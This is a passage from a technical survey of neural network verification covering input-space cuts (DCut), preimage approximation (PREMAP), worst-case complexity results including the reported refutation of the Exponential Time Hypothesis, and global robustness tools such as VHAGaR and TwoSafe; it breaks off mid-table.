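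Splitting the input box in half along one input variable is cheap, but the cuts rarely line up with the boundaries between polytopes. Hjort and Rezine, in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (2026), give an example in which such splits never succeed. For x and y between 0 and 1, the network

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

computes the larger of x and y, so its output is at most 1. The second neuron switches along the diagonal y = x. However often we halve the range of x, some box still contains part of the diagonal near the corner (1, 1), and on that box the relaxation's upper bound stays slightly above 1. A single cut along the diagonal solves the problem, because neither neuron is unstable on either side of it.

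Their tool, DCut, makes cuts of this kind. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the boundary is bent, so DCut uses two linear functions of the input that bound the neuron's weighted input from below and above. These give up to three subproblems:

- Where the lower bound is at least 0, the neuron is certainly active.
- Where the upper bound is at most 0, it is certainly inactive.
- Where the lower bound is at most 0 and the upper bound at least 0, it may still be unstable.

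DCut then rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, uses linear programs to compute the smallest box around each part, and runs the relaxation again. The linear programs contain only the input variables and the cuts made so far, so they stay small. DCut also keeps the neuron bounds from earlier steps, which remain valid on every smaller part.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut on ACAS Xu with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that halves one input range at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of the queries. On one query about property 1, DCut verified 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal verified 621,592. On one query about property 3, DCut verified 64 and ReluVal verified 33,000.

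But DCut was faster than ReluVal in only 11.59% of the queries, because it solves linear programs at every cut and ReluVal solves none. The experiment shows that following the neurons' boundaries reduces the number of parts, but it does not yet show that this saves time. Hjort and Rezine did not compare DCut with α,β-CROWN, and they suggest combining the two.

### Approximating the inputs that lead to a given output

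An engineer may want to know which inputs satisfy a property, not just whether all of them do. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. For a ReLU network and a set of outputs given by linear inequalities, the preimage is a union of polytopes, with at most one for each linear region. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates the preimage with a smaller number of non-overlapping polytopes. An inner approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, while an outer approximation contains all of them and possibly others.

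The polytopes come from relaxations. In the running example, suppose we want the inputs whose output is at least 1. As shown earlier, f(x) is never less than 2x₁, so every input with x₁ ≥ 0.5 belongs to the preimage. This rectangle has an area of 1 and the whole preimage has an area of 1.25, so one polytope covers 80% of it. If we split the box along the second neuron's boundary, x₁ = x₂, we can use the bound x₁ + x₂ above the diagonal, where that neuron is inactive. The two polytopes then cover 90%. If we also split the lower part along the first neuron's boundary, we get three polytopes that cover the preimage exactly.

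PREMAP automates this process:

1. Compute a linear bound for each output condition and form the first polytope.
2. Estimate by random sampling where the approximation differs most in volume from the true preimage.
3. Split that part, either along an input variable or along a neuron's boundary.
4. Adjust the slopes of the relaxation on each new part to improve the volume, and form new polytopes.
5. Repeat until the estimated coverage reaches the target.

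For a neuron in a deeper layer, PREMAP replaces the bent boundary with a flat one between the neuron's linear bounds. Sampling only guides the search, so every input in an inner approximation provably has the required output, but the reported coverage percentages are estimates.

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with a method that computes exact preimages, using nine networks for vertical collision avoidance with 21 hidden neurons and three varying inputs. The exact method produced 131 polytopes on average and took 6,363 seconds. PREMAP's inner approximation used 15 polytopes, took 10.8 seconds and covered about 91% of the preimage. The smaller number of polytopes is a more convincing advantage than the speed, because the difference in time is a poor guide to how long enumeration takes in general. A single layer of this size has at most 1,562 linear regions, and Bak and colleagues' tool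 listed thousands of regions per second for a much larger network.

PREMAP can also handle networks that are too large for the exact method. For a controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, it covered 75% of the preimage with 211 polytopes in 183 seconds. When Zhang and colleagues tripled the range of one input, it needed 677 polytopes and 590 seconds for the same coverage. They also applied it to a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, but only for inputs close to a single image. When each pixel could change by up to 0.09, it covered 75% of the preimage with 563 polytopes in 366 seconds.

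An inner approximation can prove that a property holds on a given share of the inputs. In one collision-avoidance scenario, PREMAP took 5.6 seconds and six polytopes to show that the network advises "clear of conflict" in at least 90% of the states by volume, but it did not determine what the network advises in the rest. To prove a property for every input, we can compute an outer approximation of the preimage of the forbidden outputs. If this approximation is empty, the property holds on the whole box. If not, any violations must lie inside its polytopes, so a verifier can search those more closely, or an operator can switch to a backup controller whenever an input falls into one of them.

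## How hard is whole-domain verification in the worst case?

No known algorithm checks global properties quickly on every ReLU network, and there probably is none. Even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, no algorithm can check an upper bound on the output in polynomial time in every case, unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from the number of inputs and the number of layers, since enumerating the linear regions takes polynomial time when both are small constants. The argument that no algorithm can be much faster than enumeration no longer holds, because it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted on 26 October 2026.

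### NP-hard and coNP-hard problems

A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if an algorithm can answer it in time polynomial in the length of the input. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(p or q or not r) and (not p or r or s) and …

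where each bracket, called a clause, contains at most three variables or negated variables. The satisfying values are the certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but whether P = NP is still open.

A counterexample is a short certificate that a property fails, at least when the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore in NP. Deciding whether the property holds is in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. The hardest problems in coNP are the hardest problems in NP with "yes" and "no" exchanged. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, no verifier can give a short proof of every true property.

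### How ReLUs encode a logic formula

In their 2017 work on Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that verification is hard by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. One encoding of this kind uses an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not r" has the value 1 − x₃. Each clause becomes one neuron, which computes ReLU(1 − the sum of its three values). For (p or q or not r), this is

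ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

If all inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is violated, which happens only when p and q are false and r is true, and 0 otherwise. The outputs of all the clause neurons therefore add up to the number of violated clauses.

Inputs between 0 and 1 can make every clause neuron output 0 even when the formula has no solution. This happens when every input is 0.5, because the three values in each clause then add up to 1.5. To rule out such inputs, the network has one more output per variable, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input in the box makes every output 0, so a verifier that proves no such input exists also proves that the formula has no solution.

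With v variables, this network has v inputs, v + 1 outputs and one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues describe the result of Katz and colleagues as covering the same setting, with one hidden layer, the unit cube as the input set, and more outputs than inputs.

### One output and any input set

In the same 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues prove that verification remains coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. They start from a problem about graphs whose edges have positive or negative weights. The question is whether we can divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and two neurons per edge, and computes

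φ(x) = sum over all edges ij of wᵢⱼ · (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ))

The bracket equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If we give every vertex in one group the input 1 and every vertex in the other group the input 0, only the edges between the groups contribute, so φ(x) is their total weight.

Other inputs cannot produce a false positive, because φ(x) is always a sum of nonnegative multiples of such totals. Take a triangle with weights 3 on ab, −2 on bc and −2 on ac, and the input a = 1, b = 0.25, c = 0. The output is 3 · 0.75 − 2 · 0.25 − 2 · 1 = −0.25. We can get the same number by moving a threshold from 0 to 1 and adding up the weights of the edges that cross it. From 0 to 0.25, the threshold separates c from a and b, for a total of −4. From 0.25 to 1, it separates a from b and c, for a total of 1. Multiplying each total by the length of its interval and adding the results gives 0.25 · (−4) + 0.75 · 1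 = −0.25. If φ(x) is positive for any input, at least one of these totals must therefore be positive. In this triangle, separating a from b and c is a solution.

Since the network φ has no biases, its output scales with its input. Froese and colleagues use this to move the problem into any input set S that contains a ball, however small. They call the ball's centre z and set the biases so that the new network outputs φ(x) + t at the input z + x, where t is the bound to be checked. If φ is positive at some x, however far from the origin, we can shrink x until z + x lies in the ball, and the output there still exceeds t. If φ is never positive, the output never exceeds t. Checking the bound on S is therefore as hard as deciding whether φ is ever positive.

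In the worst case, then, the neighbourhood of a single photograph is as hard to verify as the whole space. But in the hard networks, every neuron switches exactly at z, so all of them are unstable on every ball around z, however small. Few neurons are usually unstable in a small neighbourhood of a real test image, so local checks are easier in practice.

### When the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed

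The hard examples above need many inputs, one per variable or vertex. In their 2025 paper, which they extended in September 2026, Froese and colleagues show that enumeration solves the verification problem in

n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N)

time. The first factor is the bound from the previous section on the number of linear regions, for an ℓ-layer network with d inputs and at most n neurons in each of its ℓ − 1 hidden layers. The second, a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the problem, covers the linear programs for each region. The same bound applies to computing the maximum output or the Lipschitz constant.

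For fixed d and ℓ, this is polynomial, but the exponent can be large. With five inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies the first factor by 2⁵ = 32. With six hidden layers, as in ACAS Xu, doubling the width multiplies that factor by 2³⁰, about a billion. A general two-execution property doubles the number of inputs and therefore the exponent.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, give a more detailed bound for one hidden layer. With n neurons, m outputs and q linear conditions on the output, their algorithm takes at most

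q · O(m · d² · n^(d+2) / d!)

times as long as solving one linear program with d variables and a constraint for each neuron and each side of the input set. For five inputs, doubling the number of neurons multiplies this expression by 2⁷ = 128 and also makes each linear program larger.

They prove a similar bound for two-level lattice networks, which compute several affine functions, take the minimum within selected groups of them, and output the largest of these minima. The running example has this form:

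f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁)

with each group containing one function. Two affine functions are equal on a hyperplane, and between these hyperplanes the order of all the functions is fixed, so the network is affine there. With N functions there are up to N(N − 1)/2 such hyperplanes, which is why the number of inputs appears doubled in the exponent of their bound, N^(2d+3). The partition can be finer than necessary. In the example, the functions tie along the two diagonals and the two axes, so the algorithm visits eight regions instead of four.

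Ferlez and Shoukry point out that these results are consistent with the 3-SAT encoding, because both bounds are exponential in the number of inputs. They also warn that a bound in terms of network size can be misleading, since a lattice network may need far more neurons than a deep network that computes the same function. The 20-neuron folding network from the previous section has 1,024 linear pieces, all with different formulas, so an equivalent lattice network needs at least 1,024 affine functions.

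### A faster algorithm for injectivity

Injectivity is one global property that has a much better algorithm than enumeration. A ReLU layer is injective if no two inputs give the same outputs. This holds exactly when the weight vectors of the active neurons in every linear region include d linearly independent ones, because the active outputs then determine the input. The hidden layer of the running example fails this condition in the top triangle, where only the first neuron is active. The inputs (0, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.4) both give the outputs (0.5, 0).

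Deciding injectivity is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and as hard as any problem there. Enumeration would take about nᵈ steps for n neurons. The algorithm that Froese and colleagues proposed in 2024 instead searches directly for a region with too few independent active neurons:

1. Start with the whole space and no neurons assumed to be active.
2. Ignore the neurons whose weight vectors are linear combinations of those already assumed active. Use a linear program to look for an input in the current search area where all other neurons are inactive. If there is one, the layer is not injective.
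3. Otherwise, at every input in the search area at least one of these neurons is active or exactly at its boundary. Helly's theorem, a classical result about convex sets, implies that some d + 1 of them are enough to cover the whole area, and linear programming finds them.
4. For each of these d + 1 neurons, assume that it is active, restrict the search area accordingly, and return to step 2.

Every assumption adds one independent weight vector, so a branch ends after at most d assumptions, where d is the number of inputs. The search therefore has at most about (d + 1)ᵈ branches, however many neurons the layer has. For five inputs, that is 7,776 branches, whereas a layer with five inputs and 1,000 neurons can have about 83 billion regions, even without biases.

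### Why verification probably has no such algorithm

An algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for a parameter such as d if it takes at most g(d) · Nᶜ time, where g can be any function but c is a constant that does not depend on d. The injectivity algorithm is FPT, with g(d) = (d + 1)ᵈ, but enumeration is not, because its running time has d in the exponent of n.

Researchers show that a problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable by comparing it with finding a clique, a set of k vertices in a graph, all connected to each other. Trying all sets of k vertices takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody has found an algorithm that takes g(k) · nᶜ steps. The class W[1] contains the problems that are no harder than finding a clique in the parameterised sense, and W[2], W[3] and so on each contain the class before. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as finding a clique, so it has no FPT algorithm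 unless FPT = W[1].

In their later paper, Froese and colleagues prove that positivity, whether the output is ever above 0, is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs for networks with one hidden layer. Earlier hardness proofs used an input for every variable or vertex. This proof uses only about as many inputs as there are vertices in the clique being sought, however large the graph is.

The proof uses a version of the problem in which every vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that all sums of two of the numbers are different. Suppose that the red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue ones have 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 8. The network has one input per colour and adds up three functions, each made of narrow spikes of height 1:

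- The first has spikes at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, the red vertices.
- The second has spikes at x₂ = 4 and x₂ = 8, the blue vertices.
- The third has a spike at x₁ + x₂ = 10, the edge.

Three ReLU neurons are enough for each spike. At (2, 8) all three functions equal 1, so the output is 3. At (1, 8) the output is 2, because no edge has the sum 9. The spikes are so narrow that only inputs close to (2, 8) can give more than 2. If we subtract 2, the network can therefore output a positive number exactly when the graph contains the clique. The same argument works for k colours, with k vertex functions and k(k − 1)/2 edge functions.

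Each additional hidden layer raises the hardness by one level, so positivity for ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard. For deeper networks, the k inputs specify which k variables of a logic formula are true, and each layer computes one level of "and" or "or". If s is the sum of m values between 0 and 1, a layer can compute "or" as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is positive exactly when at least one value is positive. It can compute "and" as ReLU(s − m + 1) − ReLU(s − m), which is positive only when all m values are positive.

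The table shows how several questions become harder with a second hidden layer. The parameter is always the number of inputs.

| Question | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever positive? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Is the Lipschitz constant at least L? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Do two inputs ever give the same output? | FPT, for the hidden layer itself | W[1]-hard |
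| Is the output ever different from 0? | polynomial time | W[1]-hard |
| Is the function non-convex? | polynomial time | W[1]-hard |

Convexity is easy to check with one hidden layer because the slope changes only at the neurons' hyperplanes, which we can examine one at a time. With two hidden layers, the boundaries where the slope changes bend, and this method no longer works.

### Depth and the Lipschitz constant

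Froese and colleagues show that positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers is not limited. Their network extracts the digits of one large number. Suppose that a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and we want to know whether it can be satisfied by making three of them true. The input 472 stands for variables 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer contains steps just below 100, 200 and so on up to 900, and the number of steps below the input is the first digit, 4. The next layer subtracts 400 and finds the second digit in the same way. After the last digit is found, further layers evaluate the formula.

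The Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute exactly even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, it is also hard to approximate within any factor. This follows from applying another ReLU to the output of a network g with one hidden layer. If g is never positive, the new network outputs 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An estimate guaranteed to be within any given factor would distinguish these cases and so decide whether g is ever positive.

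Networks whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative are an exception. Such networks, including the running example, compute convex functions. Froese and colleagues compute their Lipschitz constant with 2ᵈ linear programs, where d is the number of inputs, if distance is the largest change in any coordinate, as in the earlier sections. A network with five inputs needs 32 programs, whatever its depth. If distance is instead the sum of the changes in all coordinates, 2d programs are enough.

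### What depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm must be. Trying all values for n variables solves 3-SAT in about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that needs only about 1.62ⁿ steps, which is still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, is the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n.

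If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can find cliques of size k in g(k) · n^o(k) time. The spike construction then also rules out verification in g(d) · N^o(d) time. On this basis, Froese and colleagues called enumeration essentially optimal.

OpenAI's algorithm and an independent one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) both refuted ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that both take 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) time. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n.

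The NP-hardness, coNP-hardness and W-hardness results survive, because their proofs do not use ETH. The running-time bounds derived from ETH lost their support. This does not make them false, since the new algorithms are not known to speed up verification, and some of the bounds also follow from other assumptions:

- **One hidden layer.** Stefan Szeider of TU Wien proposed a new hypothesis about graphs whose vertices form k rows of k. It states that no algorithm can decide in 2^o(k log k) time whether such a graph has a clique with one vertex from each row. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports that this would restore the old bound for cliques. Through the spike construction, it would also restore the bound for verification.
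- **Two or more hidden layers.** Molter also cites an older result about finding k vertices such that every other vertex of the graph is next to at least one of them. No algorithm does this in g(k) · n^o(k) time unless FPT = W[1]. The condition is an "and" of "or"s, so a network with two hidden layers and about k inputs can encode it. Verification in g(d) · N^o(d) time would therefore imply FPT = W[1] for these networks, with no need for ETH.
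- **Injectivity of one layer.** Under ETH, no algorithm could decide this in 2^o(n+d) time for n neurons and d inputs. Brunner and colleagues recommend using the Satisfiability Hypothesis instead, a weaker assumption from 1990 that is still open. Their method for transferring bounds gives a slightly weaker result here, which rules out 2^((n+d)^0.99) time, for example.

The refutation also removed one argument for believing that FPT and W[1] differ, since ETH implies that they do. Molter explains that one version of ETH is equivalent to the statement that FPT differs from M[1], a class between FPT and W[1]. That statement is now false, so M[1] equals FPT, but W[1] may still be larger. The remaining evidence that it is larger is that nobody has found an FPT algorithm for cliques.

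The algorithm changes nothing for practical verification. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note Szeider published the day after OpenAI's announcement, calculates how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. For the version with the best running time, the formula needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store such a formula. On any verification query translated into logic, the algorithm would try all the cases one by one, which is slower than the branch and bound that verifiers already use.

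## How can global robustness be proved without visiting every polytope?

To prove global robustness, a verifier has to compare the network's outputs on every pair of nearby inputs. Enumeration does this by checking pairs of linear regions. The tools in this section instead run two copies of the network side by side and bound how much their values can differ, in most cases at every neuron. If the bound on the outputs is small enough, the network is robust. Researchers have used this approach on networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, though often only for very small input changes, on part of the input space, or without an exact answer.

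### Why separate bounds fail

In the running example, let x and x′ be any two inputs in the box that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Checking all pairs of triangles showed that their outputs differ by at most 0.2. A verifier that bounds each copy of the network separately and subtracts the results can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 2, even if it finds the exact output range, [0, 2]. A difference of 2 requires inputs such as (1, 0) and (0, 0), which are much too far apart, but the verifier can't rule it out because the two ranges don't record how close the inputs are.

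Zonotopes have the same problem even when both copies receive the same input. The output zonotope on the full box was ε₁ + 1 + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, where ε₃ and ε₄ represent the errors of the two ReLU approximations. Each copy introduces its own error variables, so subtracting the two zonotopes cancels ε₁ but leaves four error terms whose sum ranges over [−2, 2], even though the true difference is 0.

The solution is to track the difference through the network as a separate quantity. Write Δ for a value in the first copy minus the same value in the second:

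- **Inputs:** Δx₁ and Δx₂ lie in [−0.1, 0.1].
- **Weighted inputs:** Δz₁ = Δx₁ + Δx₂ and Δz₂ = Δx₁ − Δx₂, so both lie in [−0.2, 0.2]. Biases would cancel.
- **ReLU outputs:** ReLU never increases a difference or reverses its sign, so Δy always lies between 0 and Δz.
- **Output:** Δy₁ + Δy₂ lies in [−0.4, 0.4].

This bound is five times tighter than the one from subtracting the exact ranges, and it takes only a few additions. It is still twice the true value because it treats Δz₁ and Δz₂ as independent. They can't both be 0.2, since that would require Δx₁ to be 0.2.

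### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU exactly. For an unstable neuron with weighted input z between l and u, the standard encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and requires the output y to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give y = z. If a = 0, the first and third give y = 0. For z between −2 and 2, the last two inequalities are y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 2(1 − a). If we let a be any number between 0 and 1, they combine to y ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the triangle relaxation from the first section. Solvers start from this relaxation and split on the values of a, so the method is another form of branch and bound.

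For global robustness, the program contains both copies of the network and the condition that their inputs are close. In the running example, it has four 0-or-1 variables, and maximising f(x) − f(x′) gives exactly 0.2. But the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables, and the second copy doubles that number. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) report in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* that exact methods could not certify networks with more than 64 neurons within a day.

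### Connecting the two copies at every neuron

In the basic program, only the inputs and outputs of the two copies are linked. Wang and colleagues add variables for the difference at every hidden neuron, and then replace the exact ReLU conditions with linear ones. If Δz lies between l and u, where l ≤ 0 ≤ u, the difference in the neuron's output satisfies

l·(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ u·(Δz − l)/(u − l)

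In the running example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so Δy is at most Δz/2 + 0.1 for each neuron. Adding the two bounds gives Δx₁ + 0.2, which is at most 0.3. The table compares this with the other ways of bounding the output difference.

| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on each copy, then subtraction | 4 |
| Linear program with a triangle for every ReLU, linked only at the inputs | 2.1 |
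| Exact range of each copy, then subtraction | 2 |
| Intervals for the difference at each neuron | 0.4 |
| Linear program with difference variables | 0.3 |
| True value | 0.2 |

The second row shows that linking the inputs is not enough. At x = (0.1, 0) and x′ = (0, 0), the triangles allow the first copy to output 2.1 and the second to output 0. Each triangle is valid for its own ReLU, but without the difference variables, the two copies can use opposite ends of the relaxation.

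Wang and colleagues' example network has two hidden neurons and a ReLU at the output. The computed range for the output difference is 10.9 times as wide as the true range with separate relaxations, and 1.38 times as wide with difference variables.

To handle larger networks, the method also divides the network into windows of a few layers, which keeps each optimisation problem small. For each neuron, it computes the range of the neuron's value in one copy of the network and the range of the difference between the copies, and uses both as input ranges for later windows. The method certified networks with more than 5,000 neurons within five hours. It proves output stability over the whole input domain. It is sound but incomplete, because the bound it returns can be larger than the true one.

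### VHAGaR: narrowing an interval around the exact bound

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the exact encoding and try to make it faster. Their tool VHAGaR looks for the largest score margin at which a permitted perturbation can still change the class. Every class-changing perturbation the solver finds gives a lower bound on this margin, and every part of the search space it rules out can reduce the upper bound. A user can stop the solver at any time and get an interval guaranteed to contain this margin. If the interval runs from 3 to 5, inputs with a margin above 5 are safe, some input with a margin of 3 is not, and margins between the two are undecided.

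VHAGaR speeds up the search by looking for neurons whose values in the two copies have a fixed order. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. First-layer neurons that don't receive this pixel have the same value in both copies, so the copies can share one 0-or-1 variable for each of these neurons. A first-layer neuron with a positive weight on the pixel cannot have a larger value in the perturbed copy, so it cannot be active in that copy but inactive in the original. VHAGaR passes these relations from layer to layer and solves small optimisation problems to find others. In the running example, if a perturbation can only raise x₁, neither neuron can switch from active to inactive. This leaves three combinations per neuron instead of four, and nine in total instead of 16.

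These relations help with perturbations such as a black square or a change in brightness. They help little when every pixel may move up or down independently, because swapping the two inputs gives another permitted pair with the order reversed. Only equalities remain, such as those for neurons that are inactive on every input.

VHAGaR also searches for violations before the solver starts. An ordinary adversarial attack looks for a small change to a given image that alters its label. VHAGaR has no given image, so its "hyper-adversarial" attack starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins and changes the inputs themselves, using gradients to increase each input's margin while keeping it vulnerable to the perturbation. The highest margin it reaches is a valid lower bound, which lets the solver skip all inputs with smaller margins. The attack also provides starting values for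 the 0-or-1 variables. If a neuron is active in more than 95% of the violations found, the solver first tries 1 for that neuron. A bad starting value slows the solver but cannot make the result wrong.

The experiments used image classifiers for three datasets, with a limit of three hours for the solver:

| Dataset | Networks (number of neurons) |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | fully connected: 20 and 100; convolutional: 550 and 2,077 |
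| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | convolutional: 550 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | convolutional: 664 |

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, after adding a binary search over margins to Marabou. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. It was also 78.6 times faster than the same mixed-integer program without the neuron relations and the attack, so most of the advantage comes from these two additions. In one experiment, they tested whether covering the centre of an image with a black square of 3 × 3 pixels could make the 550-neuron digit classifier change its label from "2" to "3". VHAGaR found the exact bound. The program without the two additions still had a gap of 10.1 after three hours, and Marabou had a gap of 86.6.

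The experiments also show that testing can greatly underestimate the bound. On average, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those from sampling images in the dataset and 25.6 times as high as those from random inputs. An engineer who relied on sampling would therefore trust many answers that a perturbation can change.

### Adding confidence to an existing verifier

Softmax confidence is harder to encode than a score margin because it involves exponentials, which linear and mixed-integer programs do not allow. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues built the first verifier for global robustness with a softmax threshold. It runs Marabou on two copies of the network and approximates the softmax with functions that Marabou supports.

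As explained earlier, a given score margin allows a range of confidences when there are more than two classes. The tool uses the lower end of this range and approximates the curve that relates it to the margin with 35 straight pieces, which are accurate to within 0.005. With n classes, the two ends of the range can be as far apart as

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²

This amount is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold, the tool has to prove the property at a threshold lower by this amount. With five classes, certifying 0.9 means proving robustness at about 0.57, where the property may fail even if it holds at 0.9. Athavale and colleagues therefore limited the tool to networks with two to five classes.

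They tested it on small networks trained on four datasets about people: credit applicants, census respondents, law students and criminal defendants. For the credit network, the tool found violations at confidence thresholds below 0.7, and a binary search showed in 45 seconds that the network is robust above 0.75. The other three networks passed at every tested threshold above 0.5, in at most 50 seconds. Two of these three have only two classes, so their confidence is never below 0.5 and a threshold just above that exempts almost no inputs. A network can pass such a test only if changes to its continuous inputs rarely alter its answer, so we can infer little from these proofs about how the tool would perform on a more responsive network.

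The fairness results were more informative. For the network trained on data about criminal defendants, the tool found two inputs that differed in ethnicity, were nearly identical otherwise, and received different labels, one of them with a confidence of 0.969. It also proved, in just under three hours, that no such pair exists with a confidence above 0.999. Because the tool approximates softmax, it remains open whether the network is fair between these two thresholds.

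The 2024 paper describes its networks as having up to 50 neurons, but the same group's 2026 paper reports that the largest has 15 ReLUs. The figures may differ because the first also includes inputs and outputs.

### TwoSafe: zonotopes for pairs of inputs

Athavale and colleagues published the successor tool, TwoSafe, in June 2026. It replaces the exact search with zonotopes and adds a third zonotope for the difference between the two copies. An earlier tool, VeryDiff, used these differential zonotopes to compare two versions of a network on the same input. TwoSafe uses them to compare one network on two different inputs, so it has to describe all pairs of nearby inputs in a box.

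This is harder than it looks. Take one input variable that ranges over [−1, 1], with ε = 0.1. If both copies use the same variable, x = x′ = e, the analysis covers only identical inputs and is unsound. If each copy has its own variable, the inputs can be 2 apart, and the bounds become far too loose. If the second input is the first plus a shift of up to 0.1, it can reach 1.1, which is outside the box, and the tool may report violations that cannot occur. TwoSafe instead uses

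x = 0.95e + 0.05a and x′ = 0.95e + 0.05b

where e, a and b each range over [−1, 1]. The variable e puts both inputs near a common point, while a and b move each of them by up to 0.05. This produces exactly the pairs in the box that are at most 0.1 apart. Athavale and colleagues verified this with the proof assistant Isabelle. They call the result a halo zonotope, because a and b surround each common point with a small halo of inputs.

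TwoSafe then passes the three zonotopes through the network together. At a ReLU it rewrites ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − Δz), so a small Δz keeps the difference in the outputs small even if the bounds on z are loose.

At the output, TwoSafe solves a linear program for every ordered pair of different classes j and k. The program looks for a point in the zonotopes that satisfies three conditions:

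- In the first copy, class j leads every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)).
- In the second copy, class k leads every other class by the same amount.
- The difference between the copies' outputs agrees with the difference zonotope.

If no program has a solution, the symmetric property holds. For the asymmetric property, the second copy's threshold is 0.5. Since ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, class k then only has to be the top class.

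In the running example, if the difference bound is 0.3, as in Wang and colleagues' relaxation, a "high" input with a margin above 0.3 cannot become "low". This proves the asymmetric property for any confidence threshold above 0.57. The smallest threshold for which the property is true is 0.55. The bound of 2.1 from separate triangles cannot prove the property for any useful threshold, because no margin in the box exceeds 1.

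With more than two classes, the margin condition is weaker than the confidence condition. For τ = 0.9 and five classes, an input can have the required margin of 2.2 with a confidence of only 0.69. The program must also rule out such inputs, so it sometimes fails on a network that has the property. Dividing the problem into smaller parts does not remove this error.

### Why cutting the input box can miss violations

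When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the problem. The usual method of cutting the input box in half and checking each half separately is unsound for pairs of inputs. In the part of the running example with x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, the label is "high" exactly when x₁ is above 0.5. If we cut at x₁ = 0.5, each half has only one label, so both halves pass for any ε and any threshold. But (0.45, 0) is "low" and (0.55, 0) is "high", and the checks miss this pair because the two inputs are in different halves, even though they are only 0.1 apart.

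TwoSafe avoids this by splitting the range of e, a or b instead. If it splits e at 0, one part covers inputs from −1 to 0.05 and the other covers inputs from −0.05 to 1. The two inputs of a pair share the same e, so they always fall in the same part. Because the parts overlap, TwoSafe checks some pairs twice, but it misses none.

### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks, with a limit of two hours per query:

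- **Law** predicts whether a law student will pass the bar exam, with 4 inputs and 7 ReLUs.
- **LHC** classifies particles at CERN, with 16 inputs and 80 ReLUs.
- **ACAS Xu** has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs.
- **HAR** recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor values, with 500 ReLUs.

The table gives the time for each proof.

| Network | ε | Threshold τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
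| Law | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
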